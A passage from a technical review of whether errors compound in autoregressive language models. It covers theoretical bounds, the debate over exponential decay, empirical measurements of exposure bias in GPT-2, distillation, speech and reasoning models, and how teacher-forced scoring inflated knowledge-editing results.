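*T*ε grows with *T* only if ε stays the same, and a model that trains on longer texts also sees more tokens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore asked how many demonstrations a learner needs as the task gets longer. Earlier analyses counted the learner's wrong actions in training. Foster and colleagues analysed the log loss, which is the loss language models minimise. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

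$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest total reward a complete attempt can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. If each answer gets one grade between 0 and 1, *R* is 1 and a longer answer needs no more demonstrations. If every token earns its own reward, *R* equals the length and the shortfall grows linearly with it. The corresponding bound for counting wrong actions has an extra factor of the length.

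Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during an attempt. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because they produce the same sequence of situations until they first disagree. The log loss bounds this chance for the complete sequence, so they don't need to multiply a per-step error rate by the number of steps.

The result requires that the set of candidate models contain the expert exactly and not become much more complex as the task gets longer. The second condition is plausible for models that use the same weights at every position, as transformers do. The expert must also be predictable, which human writers aren't. For an expert who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues still get a bound that doesn't depend on length when *R* is fixed, but the worst-case shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number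 of demonstrations. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. If each token earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, learners imitated trained expert networks that controlled a simulated walker or played an Atari game, and the learners' shortfall did not grow significantly with length. The shortfall did grow with length when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer strings. In support, they found that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rose with string length. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that length can still matter when longer texts are harder to represent.

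Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the condition that some candidate model matches the source. This is closer to practice, since a model of limited size has to approximate all the text on the internet, or a small model has to imitate a larger one. They measured closeness with the squared Hellinger distance, another way of comparing distributions over whole texts. In their result, the best candidate is within ε² of the source, but next-token training with the log loss picks a candidate whose squared distance is at least of the order of ε² times the length, until it reaches a ceiling. (Here ε² describes whole texts and has nothing to do with the per-token ε above.)

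The model that generates worse text can have the lower next-token training loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that one text in 1,000 from the source is of an unusual kind. Model A matches the source on all the others, but its log-probabilities on the unusual texts are too low by 2 nats per token, so its average divergence is 0.002 nats per token. Model B has a divergence of 0.001 nats per token on every kind of text, which gives it the lower loss. But when the models generate freely, A's texts are almost indistinguishable from the source's at any length, while B's small errors add up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens.

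Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can select a model that does worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows at least linearly with length. A different estimator avoids this but takes far too much computation to be practical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better than linear growth, even for a simplified class of language models. The dependence on length disappears again if some candidate is close to the source in χ² divergence, a stricter measure. Model A is not, because this divergence becomes enormous when a model gives far too little probability to texts the source produces.

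### Does correctness decay exponentially?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same feedback loop. In a 2024 interview, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argued that each token has some probability *e* of taking an answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption", an answer of *n* tokens is still correct with probability

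$$(1-e)^n.$$

With *e* at 1%, the probability of generating 100 tokens without an error is 37%, and for 500 tokens it is 0.7%. Miranda calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens at this rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. LeCun still described autoregressive language models as "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

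Miranda lists three premises behind the formula: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Independence matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. Let $e_t$ be the chance of a fatal mistake at token *t*, given no earlier one. By the chain rule, the chance of a correct answer is exactly the product of the factors $1-e_t$, however the errors depend on one another. The product decays exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level. If $e_t$ falls in proportion to 1/*t*, the product decays much more slowly, as a power of the length. If $e_t$ falls in proportion to 1/*t*², the product levels off above zero.

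The argument therefore depends on the risk of a mistake never fading and on mistakes being permanent. Mistakes are permanent by definition when only one exact text counts as right, as with the memorised passages that Hayes and colleagues scored. They need not be permanent when a model can notice a wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving its final answer. Miranda proposes testing this by fitting both the formula and the two-state process to systems in which a program checks each step of a proof, but reports no results. Fridman raised a similar doubt when he asked whether the truth in the training data would pull a straying answer back. LeCun replied that fine-tuning can cover the questions people commonly ask but not the enormous number of unusual prompts. His reply gives a reason to expect a high *e* on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can't recover.

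Long, coherent outputs can't settle the matter either. Models now write many coherent pages, which rules out a constant *e* of 1%. But if *e* were one in a million, the chance of a correct answer under the formula would take about 700,000 tokens to halve.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that the formula treats all tokens alike when only a few decide whether an answer is right. They call these key tokens. Examples are factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, whereas grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. Their alternative has two error rates,

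$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where *k* is the number of key tokens among the *n*. They argue that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context accumulates and that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, correctness falls as a power of the length. If *k* stops growing at some maximum, correctness stops falling too.

The reply depends on its claim about how *k* grows, because concentrating the errors in key tokens changes very little by itself. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 5% error rate, and the other tokens are always right. The answer is then correct about 1.0% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if the same expected number of errors is spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens. If *k* stopped growing at 20, longer answers would still be correct 36% of the time.

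The evidence that *k* grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on other researchers' work, chiefly a finding by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. Perplexity on these tokens correlates strongly with performance on long-context tasks, while perplexity on the rest hardly does. This supports the idea that some tokens matter much more than others. But if the share stays at 9%, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, and the decay is still exponential, though slower. The finding is also about dependence on context, so it isn't direct evidence of where models make errors.

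Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Uniformly compounding errors could produce such a gain, though Arbuzov and colleagues argue otherwise. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, the right answer still tends to win the vote, whatever caused the errors. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. They also keep one of LeCun's premises, since they expect a mistake on a key token to send the rest of the text in a fluent but wrong direction.

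A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that errors are independent and defines each error rate as the chance of failure given that earlier decisions were right. It also re-examines experiments in which accuracy falls steeply on longer tasks, and attributes the fall mainly to features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than the number of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. If every step of a proof or program adds another such decision, their formula again gives reliability that decays exponentially with the number of steps.

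## How large is the compounding in practice?

For a 500-token text, the theory allows the error in free generation to be anywhere from equal to the error under teacher forcing to about 500 times as large. To find where real models fall in that range, researchers have a model continue both a real text and a text it generated, then compare the continuations.

### Swapping the real prefix for the model's own

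He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and set aside a similar amount for comparison. They started each test with 20 words from a real article and added 20 to 60 more, either from the real text or written by the model. The model then wrote another 20 words, which they scored. If a model's own errors distort what it writes next, those last 20 words should be worse after the model's text than after the real text, and the difference should grow as the added text gets longer.

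They measured quality with BLEU and two similar measures of overlap with real text, and diversity with a reversed form of BLEU and the entropy of short runs of words. Each result is the score after real prefixes divided by the score after the model's own, so a ratio of 1 means the choice of prefix made no difference. Every ratio for the transformer was between 0.998 and 1.008. Only the reversed BLEU ratio showed any sign of growing with prefix length, from 1.002 at 20 words to 1.008 at 60. Prefixes of up to 100 words gave similar results, as did top-k sampling.

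These scores compare thousands of continuations with thousands of real passages in bulk, so they don't penalize a continuation that doesn't fit its prefix. To test consistency, He and colleagues compared the model's next-word distribution with the true one. The true distribution for Wikipedia is unknown, so they generated all the text with a 16-layer model, whose distribution they knew, and trained a 4-layer model on its samples. The small model was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real articles against the 16-layer model's 24. Even so, its next-word distribution was only 1% to 3% further from the 16-layer model's after prefixes it had generated itself than after prefixes from the 16-layer model. That difference is in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By total variation distance, the difference was at most 1%. Neither difference grew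 with the length of the prefix.

When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real prefix, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose by 87% to 89%. The model's own text raised it only 1% to 3% as much as shuffling did. BLEU was less sensitive, falling by only 6% to 10% after shuffling. They also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before scoring it, and the loss shrank as that gap grew, which they call self-recovery. In one example, 120 shuffled words about an air force officer led to grammatical sentences about wing commanders and victories in 1942, though the scores do not measure whether those sentences are true.

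Paid raters gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the text's quality 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real prefixes than after model-generated ones, and its fit with the context 0.11 to 0.13 points higher. Neither gap grew steadily with length. The gap in fit may overstate the effect, because raters judged fit against the prefix itself, and a clumsy prefix makes any continuation look worse.

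A large effect is possible in principle. He and colleagues describe a language of two-letter texts in which A and B are equally likely at each position. Their hand-made model predicts well after B and badly after A, and it starts with A 90% of the time. Its average error is 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own, a ratio of 1.8. They argue that ordinary training would not produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B presumably saw more training texts that start with B, so it should also start with B more often. A model that samples in proportion to what it has learned therefore tends to write openings like those it saw often in training. This argument does not cover greedy decoding, which can produce texts, such as endless repetitions, that would be rare both in the source and in samples from the model.

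A ratio near 1 does not show that the text is good either, because, as He and colleagues point out, a model that completely ignored its context would also pass their test. They also tried ScratchGAN, which is trained without teacher forcing. It mostly predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones, although its developers acknowledge that its text is worse than an ordinary model's. In the revised version of the paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), He, Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the loss is limited and does not build up along the text. They suggest that self-recovery counteracts the compounding.

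### GPT-2 against a fine-tuned copy

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and let it write up to 512 tokens. They too needed a true distribution to compare it with, and used another GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as a stand-in.

Their main measure compares the regret over the first *l* tokens, $\mathcal{R}(l)$, with $l\varepsilon_l$, the total divergence over the same number of tokens in real contexts. The excess accumulated error is

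$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{\mathcal{R}(l) - l\varepsilon_l}{l\varepsilon_l} \times 100\%.$$

If the divergences add up to 50 nats in real contexts and 70 nats in the model's own, the excess is 40%. An excess of zero means the model is as accurate in its own contexts as in real ones, and a negative excess means it is more accurate in its own.

The table shows the results for each decoding scheme, along with the share of four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step (five here) and outputs the most probable one at the end. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*.

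| Decoding scheme | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p sampling (*p* = 0.94) | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling (*k* = 100) | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

(A figure caption in the same paper puts greedy decoding at over 70%, which does not match the 60.96% in its table.)

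The teacher-forced error is the same in every row because the decoding scheme does not affect what the model predicts in real contexts, so the differences must come from the contexts that each scheme leads into. Arora and colleagues also suggest that compounding explains why GPT-2 repeats itself, but the evidence for that is thinner. It rests on six decoding schemes, and repetition is one way of straying from the stand-in, so the two columns partly measure the same thing. Beam search also has a higher excess than greedy decoding but less repetition.

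A text with low excess can still be false. One prompt came from an article about an attempt to run the Union blockade of Savannah in the American Civil War. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade. At a temperature of 1.2, which gave the lowest excess of any scheme, it wrote varied prose about General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

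Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing near-quadratically with length, because the excess percentage rises almost linearly. But the effect is far smaller than the quadratic bound allows, since an excess of 39% makes the total only about 1.4 times the error without compounding.

They also tested whether perplexity reveals the problem. The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average error per step in real contexts, but at only 0.40 with the regret per token. The first correlation is almost inevitable, since the two quantities differ only by a term for the source's own unpredictability. The data points appear to be different text lengths for a single model. If so, they show that perplexity up to a given length is a poor guide to how far GPT-2 has drifted by then, but not that perplexity would rank two models in the wrong order.

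### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from decoding. The largest figures in the table are for greedy decoding and beam search, which He and colleagues did not try. But the studies also disagree on plain sampling at temperature 1, where one reports 39% and the other 1% to 3%, though both measures compare next-token error in the model's own contexts with next-token error in real ones.

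The choice of divergence may account for much of the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a token that the source often produces approaches zero, while the measures of He and colleagues are bounded. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model usually differs from the source by 0.1 nats in Kullback–Leibler divergence and by 0.15 in total variation distance. Suppose also that in one of every 100 contexts the model writes, the source gives half its probability to a token that the model puts at 1 in 10,000. In those contexts, the divergence is about 3.9 nats and the distance is 0.5. They raise the average divergence over all the model's contexts by 38% and the average distance by 2%. Both studies could be right about such a model, because it is nearly always as good in its own text as in real text but very occasionally much worse.

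The studies also differ in how well the stand-in matches the true distribution. In the setting of He and colleagues, the source had produced the small model's training text, so its distribution was by construction the true one. The stand-in of Arora and colleagues only approximates Wikipedia, and does so least well in contexts that no Wikipedia author would write, which are the ones that matter here. Their GPT-2 had no extra training on Wikipedia, so some of the excess may come from drift away from encyclopaedic prose towards the general web text it had learned from. Their texts were also several times as long as those of He and colleagues, which makes slow growth easier to detect.

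Arora et al. object that the earlier study, by He et al., relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. He et al. concede this, calling their ratios reasonable proxies for a claim that nobody had defined well. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are tiny by present standards and neither study checked whether answers were right.

### What distillation research has measured since

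Excess accumulated error is also used in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. (This teacher has nothing to do with teacher forcing.) The stand-in problem mostly disappears here because researchers want to know how far the student strays from the teacher, and they can compute the teacher's distribution after any text, including text the student wrote.

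Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, distilled models that answer questions about images and tested them on 1,000 examples with reference answers longer than 100 tokens. With either ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers or standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at about 30%, whereas the GPT-2 figures kept climbing. The levelling off matters more than the 30% because it means that the student's total error grows in proportion to length, only about 1.3 times as fast as in the teacher's contexts.

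Chen and colleagues then changed the training by sampling four tokens from the student's own distribution at each position of a reference answer and training the student to match the teacher's prediction for what should follow each of them. This trains the student to continue from its own tokens, though only one token away from the reference. The excess then stayed between −10% and 10%, and the average score on six benchmarks rose from 64.3 to 66.4. Another method, which trains on complete answers written by the student, did worse than standard distillation, scoring 62.7 against 65.0. Chen and colleagues suspect that the student's answers were often wrong and made poor training material.

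Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, worked on mathematical reasoning, where solutions are longer. They took partial solutions to 200 problems and cut them off after 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. For a student fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions, the excess grew with the length of this prefix. It stayed flat for a student trained on the same solutions with a weight on each token,

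$$r_t = \frac{p_S(y_t)}{p_S(y_t) + p_T(y_t)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token $y_t$. The weight is small for tokens that the teacher favours and the student would hardly ever write, so training concentrates on solutions the student might actually follow. One feature of the test limits what it proves. The partial solutions came from the student as it was before the training, so the experiment measures how well the trained models continue from an earlier model's work, which is related to compounding but not quite the same.

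The gain in accuracy also depended on solution length. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the weighting raised accuracy from 58.0% to 62.6% on 500 competition problems. On school problems, which have shorter solutions, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.5% to 83.0%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that drift does harm only when solutions are long enough, though they also note that strong methods had already reached a plateau on the school problems.

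They also describe how such a model goes astray. On competition problems that both students solved, the plainly fine-tuned one kept writing after its final answer 79% of the time and gave more than one distinct final answer 75% of the time. For the student trained with the weighting, the figures were 15% and 0%. A grader who checks only for a correct final answer would miss most of this behavior.

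Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, reduced the excess in a small GPT-2 model by matching the predictions read off the student's intermediate layers to those read off the teacher's. Neither this method nor the token weighting trains the student on its own text. The results fit Schmidt's view of exposure bias as a failure to generalise.

### A large gap in speech

The effect is much larger in some audio models. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to clean up noisy recordings. A tokenizer converts the audio into discrete tokens, and the model predicts the tokens of the clean version one time step at a time. The researchers ran each model with the true clean tokens as context, then with beam search on its own output, and scored both by how many words a speech recogniser transcribed differently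 from the clean original. In a third condition, they switched teacher forcing off for the last five rounds of training.

| Tokenizer | Teacher forcing | Beam search | Beam search, last rounds without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

With EnCodec and DAC, word error doubled when the model had to rely on its own output. These tokenizers need four tokens per time step, and the model predicts all four at once, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. If each token were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 96% of the time. With WavLM, whose tokens represent linguistic content rather than fine acoustic detail, word error rose much less.

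Before the extra training, the EnCodec model had a higher word error rate than the 30.2% of a comparable model that predicts every token without looking at its earlier output, so using its own past output as context hurt its accuracy more than it helped. After the training, it had a lower word error rate than that model.

Della Libera and colleagues report a considerable drop in all their measures, but the automatic rating of sound quality for EnCodec fell only from 3.17 to 3.15. The output still sounded like clean speech but contained more wrong words. Measures of fluency or general quality, like those of He and colleagues, would have missed most of the damage here too.

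### Inserting a bad passage into a model's reasoning

Users care whether a model that has gone wrong still reaches the right answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers started the working with an unhelpful passage as a forced prefix and let the model continue. The passage could be empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution by a much smaller model. The questions covered mathematics, science and programming.

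The main experiments tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek R1. Without an inserted passage, all of them answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Every kind of passage inserted into their reasoning lowered their accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The models could often recognize a bad passage when asked, and the larger ones were almost always right when judging whether an irrelevant passage addressed a question. That ability did not carry over to their own reasoning once the passage was part of it.

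Yang and colleagues prompted the models to reconsider by adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for complete solutions to the altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half of its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

Larger models did no better, and with short passages they did worse. When the passage was only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model in this condition. In 28 of the failures, the model continued in the style of the irrelevant passage. In 29 of the failures, the model appeared to correct itself but only rechecked a step within the wrong problem. Among the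 successes, 16 returned to the original question in the middle of the working, nine recovered in the final response, and five were lucky guesses. Phrases such as "wait" in a model's working are therefore poor evidence that it has recovered.

These results are compatible with self-recovery because the two studies use different standards. The model in He and colleagues' study recovered from scrambled words by going back to writing ordinary prose. A model can easily continue a coherent passage about the wrong question in ordinary prose, but doing so takes it further from the answer.

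The experiment's mistakes were also more severe than most natural ones. The wrong solutions were complete, down to a final answer, while a model's own slip may be a single wrong digit. The passages also came from other models or from the researchers, and a model may respond differently to text it did not write. However, a natural slip might be harder to correct, because the model gave it enough probability to generate it. The accuracy figures therefore can't be converted into the per-token chance of recovery that Miranda's two-state model requires.

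### Models that train on their own output

Developers now train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Such a model has been trained to continue its own text, so exposure bias as usually defined no longer applies to it. Its errors should therefore compound less, and the distillation results of Chen and colleagues also suggest this. Their student model, however, received the teacher's full prediction after each of its own choices, whereas reinforcement learning often provides a single score for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

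The closest evidence to a direct test comes from one family of models in the study by Yang and colleagues. EXAONE Deep learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it showed the same weakness with short irrelevant passages, with larger models again tending to do worse. Practice on its own text evidently did not protect it against text from elsewhere, but this result does not show how well it handles its own mistakes. The other models in the study learned to reason from text that stronger models had written, which is closer to teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the companies do not let users write into the models' reasoning.

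Compression can bring the mismatch back. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) treats exposure bias as still a problem for reasoning models whose weights use very few bits each. To address it, the compressed model writes its own solutions, and a teacher model supplies the targets along the way.

None of these studies measured excess accumulated error in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The measure is hard to apply there because it needs a reference distribution for every next token, and reinforcement learning provides only a reward. A more suitable experiment would find the mistakes in a model's own undisturbed reasoning and count how many the model corrects before the final answer. Yang and colleagues considered this but decided against it because such mistakes are hard to detect and even to define.

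## How can supplying the correct prefix inflate a score?

A teacher-forced score can be too high even if a model's errors never compound, because the correct prefix contains part of the answer, which often gives away the rest. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Watts Humphrey works. The reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", a model that knows nothing about Humphrey may still predict "Institute of Technology", because those words often follow it.

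Suppose each word is one token and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99 (invented numbers). If only the last three are its top choices, token accuracy is 75%. The geometric mean is 0.37. The sequence probability is only 0.019, so the model would write the answer about once in 54 attempts. Multiplying by 0.02 keeps the sequence probability low, whereas an average combines the one token that tests knowledge with three that don't.

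Liu and colleagues measured the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 2,000 short factual questions from the ZsRE dataset. A second model judged whether the answers Llama generated on its own agreed with the references, and about 33% did. On the other 67%, where Llama evidently lacked the fact, its token accuracy was still 37.6%. On the questions it answered correctly, token accuracy was 40.6%, so the score hardly distinguished facts the model knew from facts it lacked. Some of the 37.6% may come from the question and not the prefix, since a question that asks for a country leaves few plausible first tokens.

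### Following a path without finding the goal

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task in which the correct prefix makes every token but one easy to predict. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires planning, because the model has to work out which arm ends at the goal. After that, each node has only one onward connection, so the model can look up the last node of the correct prefix in the list and copy the node it leads to.

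They trained small transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 of these graphs, then had the models generate paths for new graphs of the same shape. The models reached the goal about half the time with two arms, about a fifth with five and about a tenth with ten, the same rates as guessing the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan then supplied a randomly chosen first node. The models followed that arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not the goal was there, except on the largest stars, which they struggled to learn at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

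A teacher-forced score would make such a model look competent. With five arms of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three has a token accuracy of 80% but finds the goal only 20% of the time. With two arms of 19 nodes each, token accuracy is 97% and the success rate is 50%. Making the answer longer raises the score without making the task harder.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own claim concerns training. They argue that the lookup lets a model fit the later nodes quickly, after which it learns nothing from them about finding the goal. It must then learn to search from the first node alone, which is hard because the model gets that node right only if its whole search works. When they trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, where every step is a lookup, nearly all of them became almost perfect. They also replaced the answer tokens in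 the training input with a meaningless symbol, which left no prefix to exploit. A pre-trained GPT-2 model then solved the task almost perfectly on four of six graph shapes and failed completely on the other two.

This failure is separate from compounding error. Given the right first node, a small transformer followed even 40-step paths almost perfectly, so the mistake happens at the start and doesn't grow. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer no formal proof, did not test very large models, and leave open whether ordinary text causes the same failure in training. The effect on scoring doesn't depend on resolving these points, since it comes from averaging over tokens that the prefix makes easy to predict.

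A prefix can also help without determining the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the leading digits of a sum carry information about the later ones. For a model that cannot add, the sum of two random digits from 0 to 9 is equally likely to end in any digit, at 10% each. Once the evaluator supplies a 1 as the tens digit, the probability of a final 0 rises to 20% and a final 9 becomes impossible.

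### Changing one fact in a model

The inflation has mattered most in knowledge editing, which tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. A researcher picks a question and a new answer, applies an editing method, and checks whether the model now gives that answer. Published success rates were close to perfect. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that inserted bad passages into models' reasoning) tested whether edited models would also give the new answers in ordinary question answering.

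QAEdit is a benchmark of 19,249 questions drawn from three existing question sets. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, had answered wrongly, six model-editing methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time. The same methods on the same questions averaged 96.8% under the field's usual scoring, so the new questions were not the main reason for the low figure. On ZsRE and CounterFact, the two established benchmarks, the averages over three models fell from about 96% under the usual scoring to 43.8% and 55.7%, respectively.

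Yang and colleagues break an evaluation down into four parts, each of which differs between the two kinds of test.

| Part | Usual editing evaluation | Question-answering evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question | The question with a task instruction |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation with greedy decoding |
| End of the output | The length of the reference answer | A stop signal, such as a full stop or a new line |
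| Grade | Share of matching tokens | Right or wrong, as judged by a language model |

The methods also ranked differently under the two evaluations. With Llama-3-8b, GRACE, which stores its corrections separately from the model's weights, ranked second of five under the usual scoring, at 99.9%, but last in the question-answering evaluation, at 1.8%. ROME, which locates the weights that matter most for a fact and rewrites them, rose from third to first, with 69.1%.

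### How much of the fall is due to teacher forcing?

Yang and colleagues then changed the parts one at a time for Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows their results in two sequences, with one change per row. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model on the new answer, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and WISE adds a second memory for edited facts. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages the five methods.

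| Prompt | Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Teacher forcing, token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Bare | Free generation, token match | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 | 93.1 |
| Bare | Free generation, judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
| Bare | The same, without the length cut | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 | 29.8 |
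| Instruction | Teacher forcing, token match | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Instruction | Free generation, token match | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Instruction | Free generation, judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Instruction | The same, without the length cut | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

With bare questions, the average falls by 67 points from the first row to the last. Teacher forcing accounts for 4 of those points, the lenient grade for about 2.5, and the length cut for 61. With an instruction, the average falls 63 points from the original 97.1%. The instruction itself accounts for 17 of those points, teacher forcing for 19, the grade for 7, and the length cut for 20. These shares depend on the order of the changes, because each change alters the effect of the others. Even so, teacher forcing is a minor cause of the fall with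 bare questions and a major one with an instruction.

Teacher forcing makes little difference with bare questions because the methods edited the model on exactly those questions, and the tokens of the new answer were nearly always the model's top choices. Teacher forcing can inflate a score only through answers that contain a miss, since greedy decoding writes the same text when every reference token is the top choice. FT-M's 100% therefore could not change, and ROME's 98.5% could not fall by much. A five-token answer with a miss loses at least a fifth of its score, so an average of 98.5% allows misses in at most 7.5% of answers of that length.

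Putting an instruction before the question produces more wrong answers, most clearly with GRACE. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's drop to weak generalisation, which would mean that the stored correction often doesn't take effect when the prompt is worded differently, so the model answers much as it did before the edit. GRACE scored 3.6% when the model had to write the answer itself, but 41.2% under teacher forcing. The second score is close to the 37.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for a similar model on facts it did not know. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 41.2% comes from what a model can guess from a correct prefix.

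Scores from free generation aren't always lower. When Yang and colleagues tested paraphrases of the edited CounterFact questions, five of the 17 combinations of method and model scored higher in the question-answering evaluation. ROME on Llama-3-8b, for example, rose from 42.2% to 49.1%. Teacher-forced scores can also reveal severe damage on their own. After 1,000 edits in a row on Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's token accuracy on the edited questions was 11.4%.

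### The prefix also shows where the answer ends

Under teacher forcing, a model doesn't have to stop on its own, because the evaluator scores only as many tokens as the reference contains. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often generated the right answer and then kept going. One model, edited to name the recipient of the first Nobel Prize in Physics, repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answered a question about the Indian parliament with the expected name, Mary Kom, and added an irrelevant remark about boxing. A third gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on 2 April.

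The judge's instructions give an answer that repeats the correct names four times as an example of an incorrect answer, so FT-M's fall from 100% to 20.2% includes answers that go on to say something false as well as correct answers that don't stop. Both are faults in a product, but only the first suggests that the edit failed to change what the model would tell users. The edited model's instruction, which presents the question in a question-and-answer format, raised FT-M's final score from 20.2% to 52.8%, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to better stopping.

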